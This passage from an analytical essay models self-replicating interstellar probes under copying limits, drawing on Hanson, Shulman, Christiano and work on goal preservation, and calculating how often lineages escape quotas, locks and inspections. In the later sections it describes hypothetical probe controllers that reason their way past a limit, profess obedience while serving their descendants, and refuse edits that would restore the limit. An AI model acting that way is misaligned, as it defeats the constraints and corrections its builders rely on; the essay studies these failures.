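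Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, tested the effect by letting bean beetles spread through strings of identical habitat patches and disrupting the sorting in some of the invasions. After ten generations, the populations in which sorting could act had spread 8.9 per cent farther than the others, and their progress varied 41 times as much from one invasion to another.

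A difference of this size after ten generations suggests that even 37 generations could matter for probes, but the beetles started with inherited differences in how far they travelled. *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* likewise attributes the changes it found after eight generations to existing variation rather than new mutations. Probes copied accurately from one design would start with almost no such variation. The same experiment found that individuals at the edge travelled more readily but reproduced more slowly, possibly because movement used up energy. Individuals can therefore reach empty space first without leaving more offspring, and Hanson's work on interstellar settlement explains why this would happen at the frontier of a colonised Galaxy.

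### Hanson's hardscrapple frontier

The economist Robin Hanson asked what kind of settler would be at the front of an interstellar expansion after a very long race. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), settlers send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. Each seed grows a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it.

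Let *x* be the distance between a colony and its successor, and *T* the time from one landing to the next. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and it takes *A* launches on average for one seed to arrive, then *N*/*A* seeds arrive on average. The leading settlers use the strategy that maximizes the speed *x*/*T* while keeping *N*/*A* at least 1. At the maximum, *N*/*A* is exactly 1, because if more seeds were arriving, a lineage could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, still replace itself, and pull ahead.

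As a hypothetical example of how this affects the usual idea of fitness, suppose a colony can build 100 seeds after 100 years of growth and 400 after 200 years. Seeds fly 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, and one in 100 survives.

| Launch after | Seeds that arrive | Time per generation | Speed of advance | Distance in 60,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 200 years | 5% of light speed | 3,000 light-years |
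| 200 years | 4 | 300 years | 3.3% of light speed | 2,000 light-years |

A patient colony leaves four times as many successful copies as a hasty one, so by the earlier definition its fitness is four times as high. But it loses the race. Its four seeds land 10 light-years out a century after the hasty lineage got that far, and the gap widens with every generation. Selection at the frontier rewards speed, and extra copies help only as far as they buy speed. (In practice the average would have to be slightly above one, since a lineage that only just replaces itself can easily die out by chance.)

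*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes the way of life this would produce. The leading settlers devote almost no resources to luxuries, because those resources could make a colony grow faster or a seed fly faster. They ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. They accept a high risk of losing any one seed, since such losses average out over a wide frontier, but may be more careful about dangers that threaten a whole region at once.

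If competition has been intense, it will have favoured strategies that give lineages that have fallen behind a chance of catching up, so stragglers would gamble on unusually fast voyages. They would also find the best oases occupied. Hanson expects them to stay longer at each stop and send out more seeds, at lower speeds and over shorter distances, so that on average they fall further behind. If every colony devoted everything to the race, then long after the frontier had passed, a region would contain abandoned colonies and wrecked seeds.

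If a launch leaves some local capital unused, the remaining settlers can give up on reaching the front and develop their own system instead. Selection works only weakly against this use of resources, because a colony that has fallen far behind has little chance of affecting the front. A few such colonies would be enough to fill the region again. They could have almost any goals, including keeping a copying limit, and a lineage could even plan from the start to race first and pursue other goals later.

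Hanson's conclusions depend on assumptions about the settlers as well as about space. The settlers' dispositions must vary, pass reliably from parent to offspring, and persist for many generations of settlement. Technology must have stopped improving, so that no later wave can overtake the first. The settlers must also have no authority strong enough to hold them all to one standard, and such control becomes harder to establish once fast settlers are too far ahead for anyone behind to influence. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions would hold for at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years.

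The assumption that probes vary is the one most likely to fail if they copy themselves accurately. If every copy has the same goals and launch strategy, all of them advance at the same speed, and there is nothing to select. A mutant could be faster only if the original design was slower than necessary. A copying limit can slow the original design, since obeying the limit may mean launching fewer seeds or growing a smaller colony.

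### The settled interior

In a yeast colony, the cells behind the front run out of nutrients and stop growing, so the interior preserves a record of which types once held the frontier. Korolev and colleagues also show that crowding can reverse the outcome of competition. In one of their examples, a strain in a well-mixed population grows 50 per cent faster than its rival when there is plenty of room and gains ground at first, but the rival eliminates it once the population is dense. Unlike the interior of a yeast colony, a region full of probes could keep changing, because probes would wear out and each replacement would be another opportunity for selection. A crowded system may favour durable probes over fast ones.

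Replacement within a system can be enough to break its population limit. In the earlier example, the descendants of a single limit-ignorer took over a system of 100 probes in seven generations. How often this happened would depend on the escape rate *u*. With 100 replacements per generation and an 80 per cent chance that a new limit-ignorer founds a lasting lineage, a system loses its limit after about 1/(80*u*) generations on average. If a generation lasts 1,000 years, that is 12.5 million years when *u* is one in a million and 12.5 billion years, about the age of the Galaxy, when *u* is one in a billion.

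Across the whole Galaxy, however, about 8,000 of 100 billion systems would lose their limits in every generation even if *u* were one in a billion. The damage stays small if these systems remain isolated, but the new type spreads through the interior if its probes can take over neighbouring systems. If a conquest succeeded once every 10,000 years and moved the boundary 10 light-years, the boundary would advance at only a thousandth of the speed of light, but it would cross 50,000 light-years in 50 million years.

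The outcome therefore depends on whether occupied systems can defend themselves. Hanson assumes that they can, because interstellar travel takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up more than the attacker gained. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony, but they would not deliver its resources to the attacker. On this assumption, the first settlers determine who occupies a region for a very long time. The interior's mix of types is then the frontier's mix, weighted by how often each type leaves settlers behind.

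A limit-ignoring lineage that has filled its own system has no better use for its extra copies, so it might attack at odds that a more cautious lineage would refuse. A colony of limit-keepers that has stopped growing is also a stationary target. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* reports Wiley's similar observation that predatory probes would struggle to catch explorers moving outward at the same speed, but could consume probes that stay in regions already explored.

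### Which limits matter where

A quota acts mainly at the frontier, and its effect depends on whether it limits safe arrivals or launches. A quota of two safe arrivals would seldom stop a leading settler in Hanson's model, because on average only one of its seeds arrives, but a quota of two launches would stop the expansion in the example above, where a colony needs 100 launches to expect one arrival.

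Limit-keepers could respond by building tougher seeds. Hanson shows that when the risk of loss per light-year is constant, launching a trillion ordinary seeds produces as many arrivals on average as launching a million that are twice as hard to destroy, or a thousand that are four times as hard. By the same pattern, seeds about 40 times as hard to destroy as the originals would need only two launches for one arrival. But toughness takes time and material, and if it slows the advance at all, limit-ignorers that launch many flimsy seeds will have the advantage. In a full interior, a quota of two copies hardly matters, because each probe needs to make only one replacement on average and lack of space already prevents more.

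A cap per star system, by contrast, mostly restrains probes in full systems, where it is the limit that prevents them from consuming everything. At the frontier, a newly arrived probe finds an empty system and may leave before it reaches the cap. The cap slows it only if launching quickly requires a larger workforce than the cap allows.

A generation counter limits how far a lineage can spread. If each trip covers 10 light-years, a counter that starts at 24 stops the lineage after 240 light-years. To cross the Galaxy, the counter would have to start at about 10,000, which would put no practical limit on numbers, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has more than 3,000 digits. Replacing worn-out probes would also use up the counter. If probes were replaced every 1,000 years, then after ten million years the counters of all limit-keepers would read zero and only lineages with broken counters would remain. The regions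 settled last would run out soonest after settlement, because their founders would arrive with the lowest counts.

### The reach of expansion beyond the Galaxy

Selection could have more room to act if probes could reach other galaxies. Hanson assumes that seeds cannot reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. If so, the expansion would end at the Milky Way and its small companion galaxies, since the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping in which probes do spread between galaxies, at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, probes originating in only one of every 240,000 galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Kipping left mutation out to keep the model simple.

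The expansion of the universe limits how far even probes with that range can spread. Distant galaxies are receding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away. A frontier that stops at each galaxy before moving on can cover only a fraction of that distance, equal to its average speed divided by the speed of light. At an average of a tenth of light speed, it could never reach a galaxy now more than about 1.7 billion light-years away.

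If neighbouring large galaxies are about 10 million light-years apart, a lineage that goes straight from galaxy to galaxy needs only about 170 generations to reach that boundary. Probes that can make longer trips can settle a larger region, but they also need fewer generations to cross it. If a type that was 1 per cent faster appeared when the frontier was 10 million light-years from home, it would spread about 41 degrees in every direction before expansion ended, covering about one-eighth of a spherical frontier. Groups of galaxies would then drift out of one another's reach, so a limit-ignoring lineage that had filled its own group could no longer displace limit-keepers in another.

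## When valuing replication more gives no advantage

A controller that wants copies for their own sake will hurry to the next star, and so will one that wants to map the Galaxy or search for life, because every new system brings more material and more places to look. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources. If two controllers make the same number of copies at the same pace, selection favours neither, even if one values copying more.

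### Expanding first and using the resources later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, applied this idea to interstellar settlement in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy and interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Locusts would gain almost no advantage from caring only about expansion, because the Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use their resources to create happy lives.

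The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for that later stage. A probe needs a vast store of data anyway, including its controller, star charts and technical knowledge, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would enlarge the store by about one part in a billion. The engines, fuel and factory would outweigh the data by orders of magnitude, so the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99. The lag of 0.01 light-years is about four days at the speed of light, far less than the delays that meteorites and uneven distances between stars would cause.

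A small difference in speed can still produce a larger sideways gain, as it does for sectors in a yeast colony. Suppose the two home stars are 10 light-years apart, so that each civilisation starts with half of the frontier. If the Locusts can refuel only at their own bases, they have to expand around the edge of Eudaimonian territory, and the spiral formula gives their gain. If they can fly through it, they take every galaxy where their lead exceeds the Eudaimonians' head start, which is at most 10 light-years.

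| Eudaimonian slowdown | Locusts' share of the frontier at 10 billion light-years, going round | Locusts' share, flying through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 50.001% | 50.05% |
| 1 in a billion | 50.05% | All |
| 1 in a million | 51.5% | All |
| 1 in a thousand | 90% | All |

Shulman's estimate leaves plenty of room for error if the Locusts have to go round, and some room even if they don't. But a deferred goal that slowed the Eudaimonians by one part in a thousand would lose them most of the frontier. The argument therefore covers goals that a probe can carry as data and ignore until later, but not goals that change how the probe flies.

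Shulman accepted that any slowdown would be too great a disadvantage if unclaimed resources were unlimited. But the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, so competition for them ends before such a small slowdown can matter.

The Eudaimonians would also have to race as wastefully as the Locusts. Reaching 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99 per cent, for a gain of 0.9 per cent in speed. A lineage that saved the energy would fall behind by far more than the limit in the table. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to spend the energy too, because the happy lives gained by reaching more galaxies would outweigh the energy lost. They would cut back towards the end, when few unsettled systems remained, and would have no reason to burn up the last ones.

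Shulman had in mind a race like Hanson's hardscrapple frontier, and Hanson replied in the comments on Shulman's post. He agreed that settlers who controlled a large part of the early frontier could control a large part of the unburned resources at the end. But they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and start using a system only once it was too far behind the front to affect it. He wrote that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

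He was right that a designer can write patience into a program, but copies inherit that patience, and it could change in either direction. A controller that stopped too early to build its happy worlds would fall behind, so selection at the frontier would remove it. A controller that lost the instruction to stop would be at no disadvantage until the race was over. Selection therefore protects the racing half of the Eudaimonian plan, but only accurate copying would preserve the instructions to stop and build.

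### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated a more general form of the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and an extra move never hurts.

Christiano's version concerns humans who share the world with AI systems that have different goals. It is the claim that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The Eudaimonians use such a strategy when they copy the Locusts' expansion.

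He also listed ways the assumption could fail. Some goals make it easier to gain influence. Machines and institutions that pursue a goal are easier to build when someone can check whether they are achieving it, and allies unite more easily around a simple goal than a complicated one. Some values may be easier to argue for than others. Humans may also have to survive as biological creatures to decide what they want, which their rivals need not do.

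A parent probe that wants as many descendants as possible can test its offspring by counting their copies. A parent that wants its descendants to build good lives a billion years from now has no comparable test, so it is more likely to launch a copy whose goals have drifted.

Threats are another exception. The original argument assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, but a contest over a star system may destroy what both sides want. A small game from the discussion of Christiano's post, recast here for probes, shows the effect. Two lineages contest a system that contains a living planet. The first values the system at 3 if it wins, 2 if its rival wins and the planet survives, and 0 if fighting wrecks everything. The rival values winning at 3 and every other outcome at 0. An attack wins the system 60 per cent of the time and wrecks it 40 per cent of the time. The first lineage can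 attack, wait or leave. If it waits, the rival gets the same choice, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

The rival would attack, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The planet-loving lineage therefore expects 1.8 from attacking, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting and 2 from leaving. It leaves, although it has the same weapons and the first chance to use them. Deferring a goal does not help here, because the lineage already cares about something that fighting would destroy.

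Christiano described the assumption as one to adopt for the sake of argument, and the commenter Wei Dai thought even this needed care. Wei Dai pointed out that winning flexible influence is useful only if people can later turn it into most of what they really want. People who value a limit on copying, for example, may not be able to do that.

### A goal that can wait and a limit that cannot

Suppose each settled system at the frontier has enough material for 200 seeds, two empty stars are within reach, and each seed has a one in ten chance of arriving. A controller that wants copies for their own sake sends 100 seeds to each star. Another controller wants telescopes and can build one from the material for each seed it doesn't launch.

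An extra seed helps only if all the earlier ones fail, so the *k*th seed sent to a star adds 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ to the chance that at least one arrives. The telescope-builder launches that seed if this added chance, multiplied by the number of telescopes it expects from winning the star, is greater than 1. The expected number includes telescopes in every system that the telescope-builder's descendants could settle from there. The table compares the telescope-builder with the controller that sends all 200 seeds.

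| Controller | Seeds per star | Average successful copies | Advantage of sending all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope-builder, each star leads to 10,000 systems | 100 | 2.000 | None |
| Telescope-builder, each star leads to 100 systems | 73 | 1.999 | 0.04% |
| Telescope-builder, each star is the last | 29 | 1.91 | 4.9% |
| Telescope-builder with a quota of 100 launches, 10,000 systems | 50 | 1.99 | 0.5% |
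| Telescope-builder with a quota of 20 launches, 10,000 systems | 10 | 1.30 | 54% |

When 10,000 empty systems remain, the controller that wants to build telescopes puts everything it has into launching probes and builds no telescopes yet, so the controller that values copying has no advantage over it. An advantage appears as the empty systems run out. It is largest at the last one, when no later generations remain in which it could compound.

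The quota, by contrast, reduces replication most while many stars lie ahead, because it then prevents launches the controller would otherwise make. Probes whose controllers ignore the limit would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 32 generations with a quota of 20, and in about 2,700 with a quota of 100.

The telescope-builder cannot avoid this disadvantage by deciding to keep its quota later. It can build a telescope a million years late and still achieve that goal, but a 21st launch breaks the quota permanently. If the controller launches all 200 seeds and intends to be strict in future, its fitness is the same as that of the limit-ignoring lineages for as long as the race lasts, even though its instructions may still mention a quota.

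Wei Dai's point applies directly. A limit-keeper that copied the limit-ignorers' strategy would gain as much territory as they did, and could then use it for nearly any purpose except those it gave up along the way.

Whether deferring the limit makes sense depends on why the controller wants it. If it wants a quota only as a means, for example to leave material for its makers, it might decide that winning territory first and leaving the material alone afterwards serves them better. Deferral would then be reasonable given the controller's goals. But the builders would still have lost the limit, through the controller's reasoning rather than a copying error. If they wanted the quota because they did not trust their probes to judge such arguments, this is the failure they were trying to prevent.

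### Limits that cost little

Carrying a copying limit takes as few resources as carrying the Eudaimonians' instructions. Obeying the limit can put a probe at a disadvantage, but only a small one if the limit seldom forbids what the probe would otherwise do while there is still territory to win.

A cap on the number of probes per star system can meet this condition. Suppose that one probe lands in an empty system, the number of probes doubles every 20 years, and they launch seeds after 100 years, when there are 32 of them. With a cap of 1,000, the population does not reach the limit until about 200 years after the landing. By then the seeds have been gone for a century and the frontier has moved on, so the cap does not slow the lineage's spread, whether or not its controllers value copying.

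A cap of 16 would take effect after 80 years. If building the seeds takes a fixed amount of labour, 16 probes would finish about nine years late. With a flight time of 100 years, each generation would last about 209 years instead of 200, and the frontier would advance about 4 per cent more slowly. That is forty times the slowdown that reduced the Eudaimonians' share of the frontier from half to a tenth. The same kind of limit can therefore leave their share unchanged or remove nearly all of it, depending on a number that the designers have to choose before they know how many workers a launch will need.

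A cap restricts only how many probes exist at one time, so a lineage that exceeded its cap of 16 to finish the seeds could comply again by dismantling the surplus after the launch. If the designers wanted only to keep systems from filling with machines, they could have the cap take effect after the last launch. This is the closest a limit on copying can come to Shulman's deferred payoff.

Designers could postpone the other limits too. A rule might permit free copying until no empty star remained in range and allow only replacements from then on. Shulman noted that the Eudaimonians' probes need not carry their final instructions, since they could obey later orders that travelled behind the frontier, and a limit could arrive in the same way. Either version would put the probes at almost no disadvantage during the expansion, but it would also not restrain them while they took over most of the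 matter in the Galaxy. A postponed limit is therefore useful to builders who worry about what probes do with a settled region, but not to those who worry about how much of the Galaxy the probes settle.

Obeying a quota sacrifices little only when the quota is too loose to matter, as a quota of 200 launches would be in the telescope example. A lineage cannot postpone its loss once its generation counter runs out.

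### The view that selection reaches values in the end

Shulman's argument explains why a controller that wants something other than copies can keep pace for one race. Hanson argues that over a longer period evolution would change what controllers want. *On Evolved Values* (2021) starts from creatures that evolution selects for leaving more descendants in the long run. Their beliefs and values together must produce roughly the same behaviour as accurate beliefs combined with a wish for many descendants. Humans approximate this with a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly. Hanson thinks a simple, abstract goal would guide decisions better in varied and changing environments, and that with enough further evolution our descendants would therefore know directly that what they value is having more descendants.

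He applies this to artificial descendants as well as biological ones. He says it would hold under any government that still allowed selection, since creatures that needed official permission to reproduce would evolve to win official favour. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution almost entirely, which he thinks would sacrifice too much.

The telescope example shows how slow the last step might be. A telescope-builder already copies as fast as it can while copying still brings large gains. Where each star leads to 100 systems, a controller that wants copies for their own sake is only 0.04 per cent fitter than the telescope-builder and would need about 32,000 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. At 1,000 years a generation, that is 32 million years, and the probes would run out of new stars long before then. A strict quota would disappear about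 a thousand times sooner. Selection could therefore remove a limit on copying without ever producing a controller that wanted copies for their own sake.

Hanson had earlier allowed for something like this. In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list message, Hanson (1997) noted that the value "maximize your long term domination of the population" had so far been too abstract for genes to encode, so life had made do with more direct values. If some of those were equivalent in practice, evolution might never adopt the abstract one. In a note added to the 2021 essay, he also said that there may be many possible equilibria, in some of which maximising reproduction happens to serve other values too, though he doubted that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

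In a later essay, *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changed his mind. Agents might know privately that they want long-term influence, but they would have reason to profess other values to attract allies, and different agents would profess different ones. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression rather than to make decisions. He concluded that evolved values would look more like our own than he had thought. This is less reassuring about probes, because a controller could profess respect for its quota while its decisions served its descendants. Hanson notes that the gap between professed values and decisions can grow when others cannot watch closely. A probe light years from its nearest neighbour would have few observers, and perhaps little need to make a good impression.

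In *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) calls a similar claim the "grabby values selection thesis". Some values make their holders expand more, so the civilisations that control the most territory will tend, other things equal, to hold those values. Buhler considers this almost trivially true but is very uncertain how strong the effect is. He expects selection among the members of one civilisation to be much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. For probes, that would mean before lineages that ignore copying limits had time to spread.

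He considers Shulman's argument one of the better reasons to expect weak selection, though not an unassailable one. It fails in his own example, in which an agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably expand more than one that objects to "space pollution". The second agent cannot expand first and satisfy its objection later, because expanding is what it objects to. The same is true of a controller that values a limit on copying.

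The three positions disagree less about the logic than about the circumstances.

| | Copying errors and drift | Time | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Rare enough to ignore, because computers can check redundant copies | One race, which the expansion of the universe ends | For unclaimed systems, which their first settlers can then hold |
| *On Evolved Values* | Values go on varying from one generation to the next | As long as evolution continues | Never stops, whatever the social arrangements |
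| Buhler | Values vary until a civilisation fixes them | Matters mostly before values become fixed | A race for territory, within and between civilisations |

The outcome may depend most on whether first settlers can hold their systems. When the Eudaimonians stop racing, they begin to use material for happy lives that their neighbours may still be using for copies or weapons. Suppose that settlers could take over neighbouring systems, and that devoting some resources to another purpose reduced a lineage's successful copies by 10 per cent. Rivals that devoted everything to copying would then grow from one in a million to equal numbers in about 131 generations, or 131,000 years, and Hanson's prediction would come true soon after the race ended instead of during it. If settled systems are as hard to conquer as Hanson assumed in describing the frontier, the Eudaimonians can stop racing safely,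 and so can a lineage whose limit takes effect only once its systems are full.

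## Limits held as goals: prevention or delay

A controller that wants to keep its replication limit can protect it in ways that a lock on the factory cannot, by repairing damage to its own program, inspecting each copy before releasing it and refusing edits that would weaken the limit. These measures lower the escape rate, *u*. Whether a lower *u* prevents a takeover by limit-ignoring lineages or only delays it depends on how many copies the probes ever make and whether their failures are independent.

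### What a controller does for a goal it holds

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument for goal preservation into a theorem. Their agent chooses an action at every step and may also replace its goals or decision rule with any others. Whether and how it changes them depends on how it scores its plans.

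A "hedonistic" agent scores each future by the goals it will have at that time. It does best by adopting a goal that every outcome satisfies, like a chess program that uses a bug to set its own reward to the maximum and then stops trying to win. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goals but assumes its present self will make every later decision, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present goals but predicts what its altered self would do. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version of itself that it creates will also choose optimally by the original goals.

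In the earlier example, a realistic controller with a penalty of 8 for exceeding its quota would refuse to lower the penalty to 4. It foresees that its altered self would make a third copy, and it still counts that copy as a loss. A hedonistic controller lacks this reason to refuse, but its lineage might not become limit-ignoring, because a controller satisfied by everything has little reason to copy itself and selection would remove it.

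*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions that the theorem requires: the agent must evaluate the future by its current goals, it must predict how a modification would change its behaviour, and its goals must not favour modification. Some common learning methods violate one of these conditions. For example, a system that learns which actions pay off without forecasting their results violates the first.

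*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality alone would not make an agent preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not a failure to pursue its goals. This is compatible with the theorem, since the realistic agent keeps its goals because its designers made it judge the future by its present ones. Designers who left that out could not rely on the agent's intelligence to produce it.

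To lower the escape rate, a controller must also care what its copies want. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which an agent avoids creating successors with "materially different" goals, meaning goals that would lead them to act against the original goal. The agent is indifferent to other changes and has an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt its goals. Its goal was to get cars built, so a successor's actions mattered to it directly. A probe controller's attitude to its copies, however, depends on how the designers word the limit.

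| What the controller wants | Guards its own goal | Inspects its copies | Could approve of exceeding the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make no more than two copies itself | Yes | No | No |
| That as few probes as possible in its lineage exceed two copies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one extra copy would stop several others |
| That the Galaxy contains few probes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the extra copies would destroy more probes than they add |

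A controller with the narrowest goal would never choose to break its own quota, but it has no reason to care whether its offspring break theirs. A controller with a broader goal has a reason to inspect its offspring, but in some circumstances it would break its own quota.

The theorem also assumes that the agent makes perfect decisions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption. They let the agent fall short of the best available choice by up to ε at each step, and they let it discount the future, so that anything one step later counts for only γ times as much. After *t* steps, the most that self-modification can cost by the original goals is

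ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the total value available, which is 1/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the total is 100. With ε at 0.001, the possible loss is about 0.003 after 100 steps, about 1 after 700 and the full 100 after about 1,150. It grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 1 that is 700 steps away counts as only about 0.001 today, so an agent that overlooks differences of that size may accept a modification that causes it.

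An agent that decides perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal does better. Its loss in the same example never exceeds 0.2, because it preserves that goal as carefully as a perfect agent would preserve the right one. Tětek and colleagues describe these as worst cases and do not claim that every agent would deteriorate so far. For a probe, this suggests that small lapses in judgement are more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate quota, and that a controller should discount the distant future as little as possible.

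### After the goal is lost

Suppose a copy loses the goal anyway. It is as intelligent as before and now protects whatever goals it has left. It repairs its program to match the version that ignores the limit, approves offspring that ignore the limit when it inspects them, and refuses an edit that would restore the limit. Chance errors might occasionally bring the limit back, but to cancel a 10 per cent copying advantage they would have to restore it in one of every 11 copies, and the controller would be correcting those errors.

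Unlike a controller whose goals have changed, an external lock does not start working against the copying limit. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a checksum that works as an activation key, without which construction halts. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, discusses a proposal to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that a single flipped bit scrambles all of them. He argues that selection has almost no variation to act on if every device is a precise copy and assembly mistakes are not heritable. He also thinks replicators would run out of material within a few generations, long before selection could build anything complicated.

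A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if engineers built machines that replicate until a separate circuit switches them off, a single mutation disabling that circuit would be enough to start unlimited growth. The limit is vulnerable because nothing in a machine that does not care about it would detect the failure or repair the circuit.

Locks are also weaker against a controller than against random damage. Freitas and Merkle want designs so brittle that small changes reliably break them. They expect this to be achievable because engineers create designs through large, deliberate changes that random errors are unlikely to reproduce. But a self-modifying controller makes the same kind of changes, and it could also encrypt its new program if it had access to the key.

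The lock and the goal therefore each give some protection if the other fails. If the lock breaks while the controller still wants the limit, the probe makes no extra copies and can repair the lock. If the goal fails while the lock holds, the lineage has no copying advantage until one of its members defeats the lock. Suppose each probe that is indifferent to the limit has a 1 per cent chance of defeating it. In a population that doubles every generation, such a probe has more than 100 descendants after six generations, and one of them will probably have succeeded. A lock that held against all of them for the same reason, such as one whose key no probe carried, would last much longer.

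### Continual escapes

The earlier arithmetic began with some limit-ignorers already present and let every copy inherit its parent's type exactly. If a fraction *u* of the limit-keepers' copies become limit-ignorers in every generation, the two populations change as follows:

K(*t* + 1) = *m*(1 − *u*) × K(*t*)

I(*t* + 1) = *M* × I(*t*) + *mu* × K(*t*).

Harris calls the last term immigration. His growth formulas for lineages do not apply to an arbitrary trait, because the group with that trait can gain members from outside.

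Let *r* be *M*/*m*, the fitness of limit-ignorers relative to limit-keepers. Dividing the second equation by the first, and ignoring the tiny difference between 1 − *u* and 1, gives

R(*t* + 1) = *r* × R(*t*) + *u*.

If there are no limit-ignorers at the start, R is *u* after one generation, *u*(1 + *r*) after two and *u*(1 + *r* + *r*²) after three. Summing the series gives

R(*t*) = *u*(*r*ᵗ − 1)/(*r* − 1).

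The two types become equally common when R reaches 1, which happens after

*t* = ln(1 + (*r* − 1)/*u*) / ln *r*

generations. Because *u* appears inside a logarithm, large improvements in fidelity buy only modest delays.

| *r* | *u* = 10⁻⁶ | *u* = 10⁻¹² | *u* = 10⁻¹⁸ | Generations gained per millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 926 | 2,314 | 3,703 | 1,388 |
| 1.1 | 121 | 266 | 411 | 145 |
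| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

At *r* = 1.1, making escapes a million times rarer delays parity by 145 generations, the time limit-ignorers with that advantage take to grow from one in a million to half the population. Reducing their advantage from 10 per cent to 1 per cent delays parity by more than that.

In the equations, a controller that wants its limit kept can only delay the outcome. This result depends on allowing a fraction of a probe to escape. When *u* is 10⁻¹² and there are 1,000 limit-keepers, the equations add a billionth of a limit-ignorer to the next generation, and that fraction then multiplies.

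### A limited number of copies

If probes make N copies and each escapes independently with probability *u*, the chance that no copy escapes is (1 − *u*)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−N*u*). Settling the Galaxy's 100 billion stars once takes about 10¹¹ copies. If *u* is 10⁻⁶, about 100,000 of these escape, and the chance that none do is effectively zero. If *u* is 10⁻¹², the expected number of escapes is 0.1, and the chance that none escape is about 90 per cent.

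The growth equations are misleading for the same case. At *r* = 1.1, if limit-keepers leave two copies each, the equations predict about 14 limit-ignorers among the 50 billion probes of the last generation. That figure is an average, and nine times out of ten there are no limit-ignorers. The rest of the time there are about 150 on average, because an early escape has many generations in which to grow.

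In a population that doubles each generation, the expected number of escapes reaches one in about generation 19 if *u* is 10⁻⁶ and generation 39 if it is 10⁻¹². Reducing *u* a million-fold again delays this point by only about 20 generations, but here the delay amounts to prevention because the Galaxy runs out of stars before generation 39.

Prevention also becomes harder the longer the population lasts, because every replacement for a worn-out probe is a new chance to escape the copying limit. The table assumes one probe per star, replaced every 1,000 years.

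| What the probes do | Copies ever made | Escape rate that gives a 90% chance of no escape |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the Galaxy once | 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Maintain the population for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Maintain it for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

A few more redundant copies of the stored description could probably keep copying errors within even the strictest of these targets, but a self-modifying controller that alters its limit once in a million copies would miss all of them by a wide margin. A probe that lasted a million years instead of 1,000 would need one-thousandth as many replacements, so durability contributes as much as fidelity.

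Because most new lineages die out early, the targets for the settled Galaxy can be about five times looser if limit-ignorers have a 10 per cent advantage, but the targets during the expansion can be only slightly looser.

### Escapes that need two failures

A parent that inspects its offspring should make escape much rarer, because the child's goal and the parent's inspection both have to fail. If each fails once in a million copies, *u* is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², the rate that gave a 90 per cent chance of no escape.

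That multiplication is valid only if the inspection fails independently each time. As with the checksum, one error can disable the inspection for a whole lineage. Those probes still keep their quota, so nobody has a reason to notice them. By generation *n*, about *n* in every million probes have inherited a broken inspection routine, and each of them needs only one more failure to exceed its quota.

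This raises the expected number of escapes during an expansion of 10¹¹ copies from 0.1 to about 3.4. Because the escapes cluster in the few lineages that lost their inspection early, the chance of having none is higher than it would be if they occurred independently, but it still falls from 90 per cent to about 17 per cent.

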